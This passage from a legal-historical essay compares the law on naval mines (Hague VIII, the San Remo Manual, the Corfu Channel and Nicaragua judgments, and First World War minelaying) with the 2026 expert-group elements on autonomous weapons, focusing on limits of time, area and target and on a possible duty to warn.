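| Neutral waters | Belligerents may not mine them, or lay mines that in practice cut them off from international waters. | No rule. |
| Ports and coastal waters of a belligerent | Neutral ships should be free to leave when the mining begins. | No specific rule. |
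| High seas | Minelayers must pay due regard to other lawful uses, for example by providing safe alternative routes. | Every possible precaution for peaceful shipping. |
| International straits | Minelayers may not impede passage unless they provide a safe and convenient alternative. | No rule. |
| Records | Belligerents must record where they lay mines. | No express duty to keep records, though states must report some positions after the war. |

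The rule on purpose restricts little, although it looks stricter than Article II, because almost any minefield denies an area of sea to the enemy. The geographical rules are more useful because outsiders can check compliance on a chart. A navy that closed the Strait of Hormuz with mines would breach the rule on straits whatever its purpose, because the strait is the only way into the Persian Gulf by sea. The rule on free exit resembles what the United States did at Haiphong in 1972.

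The manual also covers the exclusive economic zone, a concept that did not exist in 1907. This is the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which a state controls fishing, oil and gas. A belligerent that considers it necessary to mine a neutral state's zone must notify that state and keep the mines from endangering its oil platforms and other installations.

Letts (2014), in *Beyond Hague VIII*, reduces the rules to a few principles: military purpose, some continuing control over the mines or a way to make them safe, notification, and records good enough for clearance after the war. He also points out that the part of Additional Protocol I that protects civilians from attack covers fighting at sea only when it may affect civilians on land, so the duty to distinguish a warship from a fishing boat at sea rests mainly on customary law. Letts considers that duty settled, but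 finds it unclear whether the detailed precautions in Article 57 of the protocol are also customary law.

In 2023 the Stockton Center at the US Naval War College published the Newport Manual, which a group of international scholars wrote more to describe the present law than to develop it. On mines it mostly covers the same ground as San Remo. Its main contribution is to discuss uncrewed vessels and other newer systems alongside older weapons, so an officer can compare the rules for a mine with those for an armed uncrewed boat. It has no more legal force than San Remo.

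### How selective a mine can be

Besides choosing where to lay influence mines, a navy can raise the threshold at which they respond, combine several signals, use a ship counter or, with some modern mines, switch the whole field on and off from a distance.

Thresholds mostly separate ships by size, so they distinguish poorly between warships and merchant ships. A loaded tanker may disturb the earth's magnetic field more than a destroyer whose crew has worked to cancel its magnetism. If the navy sets the threshold high to spare small craft, the mine may be more likely to detonate under a tanker than under a destroyer.

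Even a good sensor does badly when few of the passing ships are warships. Suppose 95 merchant ships and 5 warships pass through a minefield, and the sensor accepts 90% of the warships and 10% of the merchant ships as targets. Suppose also that there are enough mines for every accepted ship to set one off. The field then attacks, on average:

- 95 × 0.10 = 9.5 merchant ships
- 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 warships

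The sensor correctly identifies nine in ten ships of either kind, but 9.5 of the 14 ships attacked, or 68%, are merchant ships.

A ship counter does not help. It registers every ship that the sensor accepts, so if ships arrive in random order, the one that finally sets off the mine is still a merchant ship about two times in three. Other measures do change the result:

| Measure | Merchant ships attacked | Warships attacked | Merchant share |
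|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 4.5 | 68% |
| Higher threshold, at which the sensor accepts 60% of warships and 3% of merchant ships | 2.85 | 3 | 49% |
| Warning that keeps 90% of merchant ships away | 0.95 | 4.5 | 17% |
| Switching the mines on only while the 5 warships and 5 of the merchant ships pass | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. To get the merchant share down to 10% by improving the sensor alone, engineers would have to cut the rate at which it misclassifies merchant ships as warships from 10% to about 0.5%, without missing any more warships. The navy gets the same result with the old sensor if it knows when the squadron is coming and can leave the mines off until then. Limits on time and area work so well because they change the mix of ships that pass the sensor.

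A merchant ship that sails in a convoy with enemy warships or carries ammunition to the front may be a military objective, so the merchant share overstates the number of unlawful attacks. But a sensor cannot detect a ship's cargo, and Letts asks what follows if a mine happens to sink a civilian ship carrying ammunition. He notes that the San Remo commentary suggests treating this as a question of proportionality, with the *Lusitania* as an example. The British liner was carrying munitions when a German submarine sank it in 1915, and many civilians died.

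### The limits in the 2026 elements

The Expert Group's 2023 report called for similar limits on the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The elements the group adopted on 4 September 2026 keep limits on targets, duration and area. The day before, den Bosch told delegates that one provision was essentially "in line with the language of the 2023 report", with clarification to make it operational, according to the United Nations transcript. He was probably referring to these limits. He moved the final negotiations on human control, in paragraphs 34 to 37, to an informal session that evening.

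The elements let each state decide how narrow its limits should be. An hour-long operation over an empty stretch of sea and a month-long one over a shipping lane are both limited in duration and area. Article III of Hague VIII had the same weakness, since it required states to try to make moored mines harmless "within a limited time".

The negotiators also had to consider how many attacks a weapon may make after a single activation. Each mine explodes once, so a field of 50 can make at most 50 attacks, and a homing mine with one torpedo can make one. An air-defence gun or an armed boat can keep firing until its ammunition runs out, so its users need a limit in the software or their orders. Such a cap reduces total damage but does not improve accuracy. If the minefield in the example could attack only three ships, two of them would probably still be merchant vessels.

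The most contested limit concerned the kind of target. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS would have restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The July 2026 draft omitted this restriction, and in August the ICRC asked the group to put it back. After the adoption, the ICRC complained that governments had failed to agree on the content of any restriction, which suggests that the group refused.

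The ICRC reasons that a warship, tank or military radar will almost certainly still be a lawful target when the weapon finds it, whereas a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon. Its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, adds that the restriction would mostly confirm current practice. Armies have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against missiles, radars and warships. Most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians, many are fixed in place, and nearly all have a human supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC mentions mines as the exception, since armies have used them with far fewer restrictions.

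Most of the ships that American mines hit off Japan were freighters, which can become military objectives only through their use. If the restriction had applied to mines, a navy could have attacked only warships and would have had to give up the most effective part of that campaign. Armies that want autonomous drones to hunt supply lorries have the same reason to resist the restriction. This explains its disappearance better than any doubt about the ICRC's reasoning.

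The elements do not ban weapons that target people either. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), posted on its law blog on 3 December, after the Review Conference, still called for that ban. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiations but said it did not fully reflect the group's progress.

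### When the attack begins

The dispute about limits depends partly on when an attack begins under the law of war. A commander must check that the target is a military objective before attacking it, but it is unclear whether an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon or when the weapon finds something to strike.

According to the ICRC, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates the weapon. It reasons that the duties in the law of war fall on people, who cannot hand legal judgments to a machine. By definition, no person intervenes in choosing the target after activation, so any human judgment has to come earlier. The ICRC finds support in the CCW's 1996 landmine protocol, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment an army puts a mine in place.

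When activating an autonomous weapon, the user must be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Nobody could do this for a weapon that roams a city for a week, which is why the ICRC wants strict limits on targets, area, duration and scale. The ICRC would also confine the weapons to places without civilians.

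Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that activation is too early to finish verifying a target. It divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the target is in law, and confirming that the particular object about to be struck fits that description. The person who launches the weapon can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets. But that person cannot confirm that a shape on a road is a rocket launcher rather than an ice-cream van, because the weapon will encounter it later, when only the machine is there to check. The example comes from the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of Sari's argument. The same problem applies to proportionality, since nobody can weigh the danger to bystanders without knowing where the strike will be.

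Sari also accuses the ICRC of inconsistency. The ICRC accepts that an attacker must keep checking a target's status and gathering information during an attack. If the attack begins when the weapon is activated, all later checks happen during the attack, and the machine has to make them. Sari adds that if machines could never perform any part of a legal assessment, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw.

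He sees three ways to complete the duty after launch. The weapon can refer the decision to a person, which slows it down and defeats much of its purpose. It can make the assessment itself, but current technology cannot assess proportionality. Or it can break off whenever the situation exceeds its abilities, which would make it much less useful because it would have to do so whenever civilians or their property were at risk.

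Sari is right that people cannot finish checking a target before they know what it is. But the ICRC's position is stronger than he allows, because its limits are meant to make the later check less important. If the only large objects in an area are enemy warships, the commander does not need to know which one the weapon will find. His objection is strongest where lawful and unlawful targets mix, and the ICRC would keep autonomous weapons out of those places anyway.

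### Both views applied to a minefield

Neither side developed its argument for war at sea, and Letts's doubts about how far the rules on precautions apply at sea affect both arguments. But minefields are a useful test of them because people have been activating mines and leaving them for more than a century.

In the ICRC's view, an officer laying moored contact mines has to judge, before they go live, whether the ships that will foreseeably enter the field are lawful targets. A field across the entrance to a naval base, with a warning to merchant ships, might meet this test. The same mines across a busy trade route would not, unless the navy could keep merchant ships out. Letts notes that the San Remo commentary also treats laying mines as an attack, but he considers the question unsettled. He doubts that the officer can do much about proportionality, because nobody laying a mine can know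 who will be on board a ship that strikes it months later.

Sari's view is hard to apply to the contact mine. The mine detects only a blow to its horn, so nobody and nothing checks the target after it is laid. One could conclude that the duty to check is never met and that contact mines are unlawful wherever a civilian ship might pass. But the duty covers only feasible checks, and none may be feasible once the minelayer has left. On that reading, the law would require less of navies that laid cruder mines, which would reward them for buying the crudest. To avoid this, the duty would have to cover the choice of weapon, so that a navy with selective or switchable mines could not lay crude ones in a shipping lane and then argue that it had no way to check targets.

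His account fits CAPTOR much better. People decided in advance that enemy submarines were lawful targets and chose the sounds to listen for, and the capsule compared what it detected with those sounds. It could distinguish neutral submarines only if its stored signatures were exact enough, so the navy still had to choose waters where neutral submarines were unlikely. A controlled mine avoids this difficulty because an observer on shore watches the ship and closes the circuit, completing all four tasks at the moment of attack. Sari considers this arrangement self-defeating for autonomous weapons, but harbour defenders preferred it where they could lay the cable.

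The case of the 95 merchant ships and 5 warships shows where the two views agree. If the navy leaves the final check to the sensor, as Sari would allow, whether that check is good enough depends on the traffic as much as on the sensor. The sensor has no information about the traffic as a whole, so somebody has to estimate it before switching the mines on, and set the area and hours accordingly. Sari accepts a version of this, since he would let a machine perform a check only if its operator can anticipate how well it will do so. Even if the machine makes the final check, then, someone has to decide at activation whether to trust it in that place and for that length of time.

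Under both views, the navy's duties also continue after it lays the mines. The ICRC considers the attack already under way, so the attacker must keep taking precautions. Sari considers the check incomplete. If a navy learns that a passenger ferry has begun to use a mined channel, it should switch the mines off if it can. Letts asks whether states must keep reassessing the need for a minefield or need only announce it, and finds no clear answer. An announcement protects only the ships that receive it and can take another route.

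## Warning ships and neutral states

A captain who knows where a minefield is can sail around it, so a warning can protect merchant ships even from mines that cannot distinguish them from warships. Articles III and IV of Hague VIII deal with warnings. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has since held two governments responsible for failing to warn ships about mines, but it did not apply the treaty in either case.

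### Articles III and IV

Under Article III of the *Convention (VIII) relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, a navy that uses moored contact mines must take "every possible precaution" for the security of peaceful shipping. The delegates listed no precautions. The obvious ones would be pilots, a marked safe channel, and patrol boats that turn ships back.

The duty to give notice is more exact, but two conditions weaken it. It begins only when the mines "cease to be under surveillance", presumably because the delegates expected a guard ship to warn anyone who came near before then. Even after surveillance ends, the belligerent has to announce the danger zone only "as soon as military exigencies permit". The belligerent itself judges when that is, without having to give a reason or meet a deadline. Chatham House's experts concluded that a failure to give notice immediately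 is not automatically a violation.

The mines off Port Arthur in May 1904 show what the exception allows. If the Russians had announced their 50 mines, the Japanese squadron would have taken another course. If Article III had existed then, it would have let the Russians stay silent at least until two Japanese battleships sank the next day. After that the Japanese knew about the field, and the military case for silence became weaker. But a navy could still argue, perhaps for the rest of the war, that the enemy did not know how far the field extended.

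The convention gives less support to another excuse for withholding notice, the need to hide the minefield's layout. A belligerent has to announce "danger zones", not the position of each mine, so it can declare an area much larger than the minefield and keep the layout secret. Under Article V it owes the enemy exact positions only when the war is over. The wish to surprise the enemy may still be a reason to withhold notice.

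Article IV is stricter with neutral states that mine their own coasts. They must tell shipowners in advance where the mines are and inform other governments at once, with no exception for military needs. This makes sense because a neutral has no enemy to surprise. Its mines are meant to keep the warring fleets out of its waters, and they do that best if the fleets know about them.

Both articles direct the notice to shipowners and governments, who may be unable to reach a captain already at sea. Few merchant ships had radio in 1907. Chatham House also describes a later exception, under which a belligerent need not give notice of controlled mines used only against military objectives. A neutral captain then depends on the navy's operators and equipment without knowing that the mines are there.

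### Why a navy may prefer to announce its mines

A navy that lays mines to keep ships out of an area benefits from announcing them. Owners and crews refuse to enter a port they know is mined, so an announcement can close it the same day without sinking anything, as Nixon's did at Haiphong in 1972. A secret minefield closes a port only after it has sunk a ship and the news has spread.

A state can also announce a minefield larger than the one it has laid. In August 1904 the Russian fleet turned away from drifting mines that may never have existed. An enemy who doubts a declaration has to search the whole area to disprove it, which is slow. According to Chatham House, a minehunting ship typically takes several hours to neutralise a mine after detecting it.

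However, a navy that hopes to sink battleships has reason to hide its mines. An announcement also tells the enemy where to send its minesweepers, and a warship on an urgent mission may risk the passage anyway. A merchant captain's chance of a warning therefore depends largely on the navy's purpose. A navy that wants to close the water will probably announce its mines even without a treaty. Article III matters most when the navy wants to sink ships, but that is also when the exception for military needs is easiest to invoke.

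Warning ships about a minefield protects crews much better than it protects trade. An announced minefield is an efficient way to stop neutral commerce, and Article II does little to prevent this.

### The Corfu Channel case

The North Corfu Channel runs between the Greek island of Corfu and the mainland, partly through Albanian waters. The British navy swept it in October 1944, found no mines and announced a safe route, then checked the route twice early in 1945. The International Court of Justice describes what happened next in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949).

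On 15 May 1946 an Albanian battery fired towards two British cruisers in the Corfu Channel without hitting them. Albania insisted that foreign ships needed its permission to pass. Britain rejected this and warned that its ships would return fire. In September the Admiralty asked its Mediterranean commander whether the Albanians had "learnt to behave themselves" and whether any British ships had used the channel since August.

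On 22 October the cruisers *Mauritius* and *Leander* and the destroyers *Saumarez* and *Volage* left Corfu and sailed north. Shortly before three in the afternoon, *Saumarez* struck a mine outside the Bay of Saranda. *Volage* took it in tow and struck another mine, but still brought *Saumarez* back to Corfu. The explosions killed 44 British sailors and injured 42, according to The Spectator's *Verdict Against Albania* (1949). Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored contact mines of the German GY type at the same place.

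Britain took Albania to court and argued, among other things, that Albania had laid the mines. Britain offered almost no evidence for this, and Albania pointed out that it had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats. Britain focused instead on Yugoslavia, Albania's ally. A former Yugoslav officer, Karel Kovacic, testified that he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers at Sibenik, and that the ships left port around 18 October. The judges found this insufficient for such a serious charge and concluded that the minelayers remained unknown.

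Britain's last argument was that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The judges did not accept that a state must know about everything that happens in its waters, or that it has to prove that it did not know. But a victim usually cannot collect evidence on another state's territory, so they allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence if it left no room for reasonable doubt.

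Some of that evidence came from Albania's conduct. Its government had kept a close watch on the channel since May, and its coastal lookouts had orders to report every movement. After the British sweep, the government protested to the UN about the British ships but not about the mines, although someone had apparently laid them in its waters without its consent. Nor did it appoint a commission to investigate the explosions, as Greece immediately did.

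The rest of the evidence concerned what the lookouts could have seen. The court's naval experts estimated that the minelayers had spent two to two and a half hours in the area. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore. On the moonless evening of 28 January 1949, the experts had a blacked-out motor ship, 27 metres long and very low in the water, sail past an Albanian lookout post at St George's Monastery. Observers heard its engine at 1,800 metres, sighted it at 570 metres and could follow it until it was about 1,900 metres away. The experts considered it indisputable that a normal watch with binoculars would have noticed the minelaying.

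The judges inferred that Albania knew about the minelaying. The inference is strong because Albania had insisted for months that it guarded the channel closely, so it could hardly claim that its watch had been careless. But the court had no document or witness to show that anyone had reported the minelayers. The vote was 11 to 5, according to the International Court of Justice's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). The Soviet judge, Krylov, objected that a court could not condemn a state on probabilities.

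### What Albania should have done

The duty to warn was hardly in dispute. Albania's lawyer conceded that his government would have been responsible if it had known about the mines in time. Britain had relied on Hague VIII, but the judges observed that the treaty applies in wartime. They based the duty on broader principles, including "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war", the freedom of shipping, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

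In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice distinguished a general notice to all shipping from an immediate warning to ships in danger. If the mines had been laid only the night before, a general notice might have been impossible. But Albanian lookouts reported the British squadron at about one o'clock, almost two hours before *Saumarez* struck a mine. The Albanian authorities could have warned the ships in that time but did not. The court therefore held Albania responsible and said it must pay compensation, leaving the amount to later proceedings.

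Articles III and IV bind only the state that lays the mines. Under the Corfu judgment, a state must also warn about mines that someone else has laid if it knows they are in its waters. Article III lets a belligerent leave a minefield unannounced while it keeps watch over it. The Corfu case shows that watching does not replace a warning, because the ships sailed into the mines off Saranda while lookouts were watching.

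The judges also held unanimously that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by clearing mines from the channel without its consent. Chatham House's experts doubted that this ruling would carry much weight today, since the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives ships a stronger right to pass through international straits. Where the ruling does apply, foreign ships depend even more on the coastal state's warning, because their own navies may not clear the mines without its consent.

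### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the United States was funding the contras, an armed movement fighting Nicaragua's government. In late 1983 or early 1984 the American president authorised a government agency to mine Nicaraguan ports. Early in 1984, people paid by the agency and supervised by American agents laid mines in or near El Bluff, Corinto and Puerto Sandino. The mines injured people and damaged property. The United States gave shipping no public, official warning before or after the mines were laid.

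The International Court of Justice established these facts in *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). It held the United States responsible for the mining because the people who laid the mines acted on American instructions. It did not hold the United States responsible for everything the contras did, because funding and training them did not amount to effective control of their operations.

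The judges could not apply Hague VIII because the United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction with a reservation that kept multilateral treaties out of this case. The United States also argued that the judges should not apply the customary rules on the use of force, because treaties such as the UN Charter had absorbed them. The judges rejected this argument, reasoning that a customary rule continues to exist beside a treaty rule with the same content and binds a state even when a court cannot apply the treaty.

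In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice noted that Articles III and IV of the 1907 Hague Convention on mines require precautions and notice even in wartime. It concluded that a state breaches the principles of humanitarian law underlying the convention if, in peacetime, it lays mines without warning in any waters where foreign ships have a right to pass. The failure to warn was a separate wrong from laying mines in another state's waters, which was already unlawful.

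The judges wrote of "mines" in general, so the duty to warn does not depend on whether a mine fires on contact. It also applies to states outside Hague VIII, so the all-participation clause is not an obstacle. Because the United States had given no warning at all, the judges did not have to decide whether a late or vague one would be enough, or how long a belligerent may stay silent for military reasons. The Corfu case had not raised the second question either.

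Judge Roberto Ago had reservations about how easily his colleagues found customary rules that matched major treaties. His examples were mainly the Geneva Conventions, but the doubt applies here too. It is easier to accept that custom includes a general duty to warn of mines than that it includes every detail of Article III. Letts states only the general duty, under which belligerents must notify others of minefields.

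### No warning duty in the 2026 elements

Under the December 2025 working draft of the GGE on LAWS, states should operate autonomous weapons within "a defined perimeter", but they would not have to record where the weapons are or tell anyone outside the armed forces where that perimeter is.

The adopted elements also appear to lack a duty to warn. In September 2026 den Bosch, who had chaired the Expert Group, presented them to a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed the characterisation of the weapons, the application of the law of war, human control and judgment, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. He did not mention warnings. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and deletions, but these cannot explain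 the omission, since the December draft contained no duty to warn.

The ICRC wanted stronger rules than most governments did, but its August working paper did not ask for a duty to notify. The competing proposals at the November conference dealt mainly with the form and timetable of an instrument. None of the published texts discussed here contains such a duty, which suggests that governments have neglected the idea more than rejected it.

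Existing law fills part of the gap by requiring an attacker to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. This exception resembles the one in Article III. When the warning is due depends on when an attack begins, which is disputed. If the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, as the ICRC holds, the warning is due before activation, but if it begins only when the machine has found a target, nobody may be in a position to warn the people nearby.

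### What a warning duty could contain

The simplest measure would be for a belligerent to declare an area and dates before activating weapons that will remain in place for days, such as armed boats on patrol or drones anchored off an enemy's coast. As with a danger zone, the declared area could be larger than the one the weapons cover, so the enemy would not learn where they are.

Notice to civilian traffic would work best at sea and in the air, where authorities already send navigational warnings to ships and pilots. The Corfu judgment suggests also giving an immediate warning to anyone who approaches. A moored mine cannot do this, but an armed boat can broadcast by radio, and its base may be watching the same traffic. Chatham House reports that the United States already accepts a similar duty for mines. In the US view, a state may lay armed mines in international waters in self-defence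 before a war, but must keep enough of a presence there to warn approaching ships.

A drone or boat that loses its link to its operator is also in much the same position as mines that "cease to be under surveillance". The operator usually knows its last position and roughly how long its fuel or battery will last, which is enough for a useful warning. The warning would matter most if the device that should disable the weapon had failed.

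Keeping records would put militaries at the least disadvantage, because the records can stay secret until the fighting ends. Hague VIII does not expressly require them, but Chatham House's experts reasoned that a navy cannot meet its duties to notify and clear unless it knows where its mines are. The CCW's own landmine protocol goes further, requiring armies that scatter mines from aircraft or artillery to record the estimated area's coordinates, the number and type of mines, the date, and the time after which the mines should self-destruct. A similar record for an autonomous weapon would give the launch point, the search area, the kind of target and the expiry time. Clearance teams could use it to look for weapons that never came back, and investigators could use it to check whether a strike took place inside the announced area.

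The main argument for these duties is that a warning can give protection that a better sensor cannot. In the earlier worked example of a minefield, a notice to merchant ships protected them better than a more selective mine did. If states published the area, outsiders could also check at least one of the limits that states now set for themselves.

### Objections

Many autonomous weapons move, so they are harder to warn about than a minefield, which stays where it is. A drone that flies at 100 km/h for two hours could end up anywhere within 200 kilometres of its launch point, an area of about 126,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Greece. A warning that broad would be useless to a pilot or a farmer. If software confines the drone to a box ten kilometres by ten, the warning needs to cover only 100 square kilometres. A duty to warn therefore makes sense only with a firm limit on area,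 and it suits weapons that patrol or wait much better than those that strike within minutes of launch.

Armies will also object that a warning gives away surprise. This is true of an ambush on a supply column, and negotiators would probably have to allow some delay, as the delegates did in 1907. But the new exception could be narrower than "military exigencies". The right to delay could end after a fixed number of hours, or once the enemy has plainly discovered the weapons, for example by coming under attack from them.

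The exception for controlled mines would be a bad model for rules on autonomous weapons. If states did not have to announce weapons that they use only against military objectives, every army would say its weapons qualify, and the duty to announce would apply to almost nothing.

Some governments would resist any new duty. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye had stated that the elements create no new legal obligations and should not require states to share source code or training data. A notice of area and dates would reveal neither, so the concern about sharing is easy to address. The objection to new obligations applies to every proposal for a binding rule.

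The hardest objection concerns civilians on land. A merchant ship can usually take another route, and the San Remo Manual expects minelayers to provide one in some waters. But a farming family, a hospital patient or someone caring for an elderly parent may have nowhere to go. Leaving may also be more dangerous than staying if the road runs through the same area. Even at Haiphong, most foreign ships stayed in port despite the warning.

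A declared area could make matters worse if soldiers treated everyone who remained in it as an enemy. Belligerents have used declarations to pressure civilian traffic, as in the North Sea during the First World War. Under the law of war, civilians who ignore a warning or cannot act on it keep their protection, and the attacker must count them when judging proportionality. A treaty would need to repeat this rule in the same article as the duty to warn. In a town, where many people will stay whatever the army announces, the attacker would have to keep autonomous weapons out or have a person decide whether to strike.

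## Whether states kept the rules in the two world wars

A German mine sank a British cruiser within two days of Britain's entry into the First World War. Both countries had ratified Hague VIII, and the British government soon accused Germany of breaking it. Formally, however, the convention did not apply in either world war.

### The all-participation clause

Under Article VII, the convention applies between its parties and "only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention". A single outsider in a war therefore releases everyone, including parties that are fighting each other. The list of ratifications kept by the Verdragenbank makes it possible to check both wars:

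| War | Belligerents that had ratified | Belligerents that had not |
|---|---|---|
| 1914–18 | Germany, Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Belgium and Japan; later Romania, the United States and others | Serbia and Russia; later the Ottoman Empire, Italy, Bulgaria and Greece |
| 1939–45 | Germany, Britain and France; later Japan, the United States and others | Poland; later Italy, Greece and the Soviet Union |

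Serbia alone was enough to keep the convention from applying in 1914. It was landlocked and had never joined, and the war began when Austria-Hungary attacked it on 28 July. Italy, the Ottoman Empire, Bulgaria and Greece had signed the convention without ratifying it, so any one of them would also have ended its application by entering the war. In 1939, Poland had the same effect from the first day of the war.

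The clause meant that a state did not have to follow rules that one of its enemies was free to ignore. But no navy could know in peacetime whether the rules would apply in its next war, so navies had less reason to spend money on safer mines.

In public, British ministers argued as if the clause did not exist. In November 1914 the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, told the House of Commons that Germany had "duly signed and ratified" the convention and then breached it, and that Britain had announced its own minefield in accordance with the same treaty. He did not mention Serbia or Russia. Because ministers invoked the treaty in this way, it is still worth comparing what the navies did with its text, even though it did not formally apply.

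### German mines in 1914

On 5 August 1914 British destroyers found the *Königin Luise*, a converted German steamer, laying mines in the southern North Sea, and sank it. The cruiser *Amphion* hit a mine the next day. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, told the British parliament that the explosion had killed nearly 130 people outright, as well as twenty German prisoners rescued from the minelayer (Hansard 1914). He condemned the scattering of contact mines where neutral merchant ships might hit them, but he did not claim that it broke the treaty.

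The Admiralty made that claim on 23 August, in a statement reprinted by *The Use of Submarine Mines* (1915), a note in an American law journal. The Admiralty complained that the German mines did not become harmless after a certain number of hours and that Germany had not laid them as part of a definite military plan, such as closing a naval port. Both arguments were legally weak. The mines were moored, and Article I sets a time limit only for drifting mines. The convention also did not require a definite military plan, because the delegates of 1907 had dropped all limits on where navies could lay mines.

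On 17 November, according to Hansard, Asquith made a better case, accusing Germany of two breaches. He said its mines stayed live after breaking loose, contrary to Article I, and that it had taken no precautions for peaceful shipping, kept no watch over the mines and announced no danger zones, contrary to Article III. He also accused Germany of mining trade routes to endanger trade with Britain, but did not list this as a breach. Article II would not have supported that charge, because Germany had excluded the article.

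In a note to the United States early in 1915, the British government counted 25 neutral vessels that mines had reportedly destroyed on the high seas. The figure covers only the first months of the war. Britain cited it to argue that mines harmed neutral trade more than British searches for contraband did, but did not prove that all the mines were German.

Neutral governments also appealed to the convention. In September 1914 several Italian fishing boats reportedly hit floating mines that Austria-Hungary had laid in the Adriatic. Italy protested that this violated the Hague rules, although it had not ratified them.

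### Britain's change of mind

On 11 August 1914 the American ambassador in London, Page, cabled the Admiralty's assurance that it had laid no mines in navigable waters, and would lay none, except at the entrances of ports it wished to defend (*The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*, 1914). On 23 August the Admiralty repeated that Britain had laid no mines but reserved "the utmost liberty of retaliatory action".

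Seven weeks after the assurance to the Americans, Asquith approved minelaying in the North Sea. In a letter dated 29 September, he urged Churchill to begin "without stinting, and if necessary on a Napoleonic scale". According to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1914), Asquith wrote after a conference on the attitude of the United States. Dunley dates the order to October, when the navy began to carry it out.

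The British government gave different reasons for laying mines in public and in private. On 2 October the Admiralty announced that German minelaying and submarines had forced it to take counter-measures. The Spectator (1914) approved, pointing out that Britain had specified the mined area and left passages for merchant ships on both sides. On 1 October, Churchill had telegraphed Admiral Jellicoe, the commander of the main British fleet, about cabinet pressure for a minefield between Dover and the Netherlands. According to the Churchill Archives Centre, its purposes were to block submarines, help protect Antwerp and "strangle ship movement from Rotterdam".

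Rotterdam was a neutral port, so this supports Dunley's statement that the cabinet discussed using mines against neutral vessels. But Article II covers only enemy coasts and ports, so it would not have prohibited even an openly stated plan to close Rotterdam.

Britain's two months of restraint are weak evidence that the treaty worked, because the navy had other reasons to hold back. In his prize-winning essay *Anti-access for Sea Control*, the retired Australian admiral Goldrick describes a navy with a handful of slow, old minelayers and very unreliable mines. During one operation in October 1914, several mines exploded almost as soon as they entered the water. Many officers also disliked the weapon. Exercises before the war gradually weakened this prejudice but did not remove it, according to Defence-in-Depth's *Infernal Machines* (2018). Goldrick counts the 1907 rules among the restraints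 on Britain, but he attributes its caution early in the war mainly to anger in neutral countries at the blockade.

### The North Sea, 1914 to 1918

Britain declared the whole North Sea a "military area" from 5 November 1914, where ships would be in the gravest danger from mines, and directed all ships crossing it into a narrow passage under British supervision. Asquith justified this mainly by a minefield that had appeared off the north coast of Ireland in late October. He said that no German warship could have laid it, and that a merchant ship under a neutral flag must have done so.

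He was wrong, because the minelayer was the *Berlin*, a liner that the German navy had converted. According to Hansard, the Admiralty's spokesman had told the House of Lords in September that it had no evidence of minelaying under neutral flags and that newspaper stories about it were untrue. The new accusation helped the government by giving it a reason to inspect neutral ships, which was much easier in a narrow, supervised passage.

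The North Sea covers about 570,000 square kilometres, and British mines occupied a small part of it. Announcing such an area satisfied the wording of Article III but gave a captain almost no idea where the mines were. When the United States asked for their positions, Britain replied in December that "military exigencies" prevented it from giving them, as Page reported. The delegates had written this exception into Article III. Britain instead offered pilots for the Tyne and the Firth of Forth, and promised that ships could use those ports safely if they followed instructions.

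British minelaying grew slowly and then very fast. Goldrick gives these figures for mines laid in the Heligoland Bight, the corner of the North Sea through which German ships and submarines left port:

| Year | British mines laid in the Heligoland Bight |
|---|---|
| 1915 | More than 4,000 |
| 1916 | 1,782 |
| 1917 | 15,686 |

The 1915 mines achieved little because many were duds and broken moorings soon revealed the fields. The 1917 campaign was much more effective. Germany lost 33 surface vessels and at least six submarines in the Bight that year, and had to use battleships to protect its minesweepers.

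In June 1917 Britain extended its announced danger area in the Bight. The Dutch and Danish governments protested, and in July Britain accepted a compromise that reduced the area only slightly. The Dutch then marked a channel for merchant ships with buoys and lights. British minelayers used the markers to check their positions before approaching the German coast. Neutral pressure had produced the kind of safe route that Article III calls for, while barely hindering the British campaign.

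Britain also fitted mines in the Bight with soluble plugs that were meant to make them sink, and so become harmless, after 38 days. Goldrick explains that the navy wanted to sail through the area again or lay fresh mines there. The plugs proved unreliable, and officers feared that an old minefield had sunk at least one of their own minelayers.

The largest minefield of the First World War was the 1918 barrage of some 70,000 mines between Scotland and Norway. The mines were so unreliable that after one operation an escort ship recorded about 180 explosions in six hours. The barrage sank an estimated six submarines. Norway agreed to mine its own waters to close a gap at the eastern end.

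A year before the work began, the United States was still neutral and opposed such closures. In February 1917, in *The Secretary of State to the British Ambassador (Spring Rice)*, Secretary of State Lansing reserved the right to challenge Britain's mined danger areas and wrote that closing parts of the high seas to commerce had not become a settled principle of international law. Two months later the United States, until then the strongest neutral critic of mining, was at war with Germany, and in 1918 it laid most of the barrage.

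### Magnetic mines and German exports in 1939

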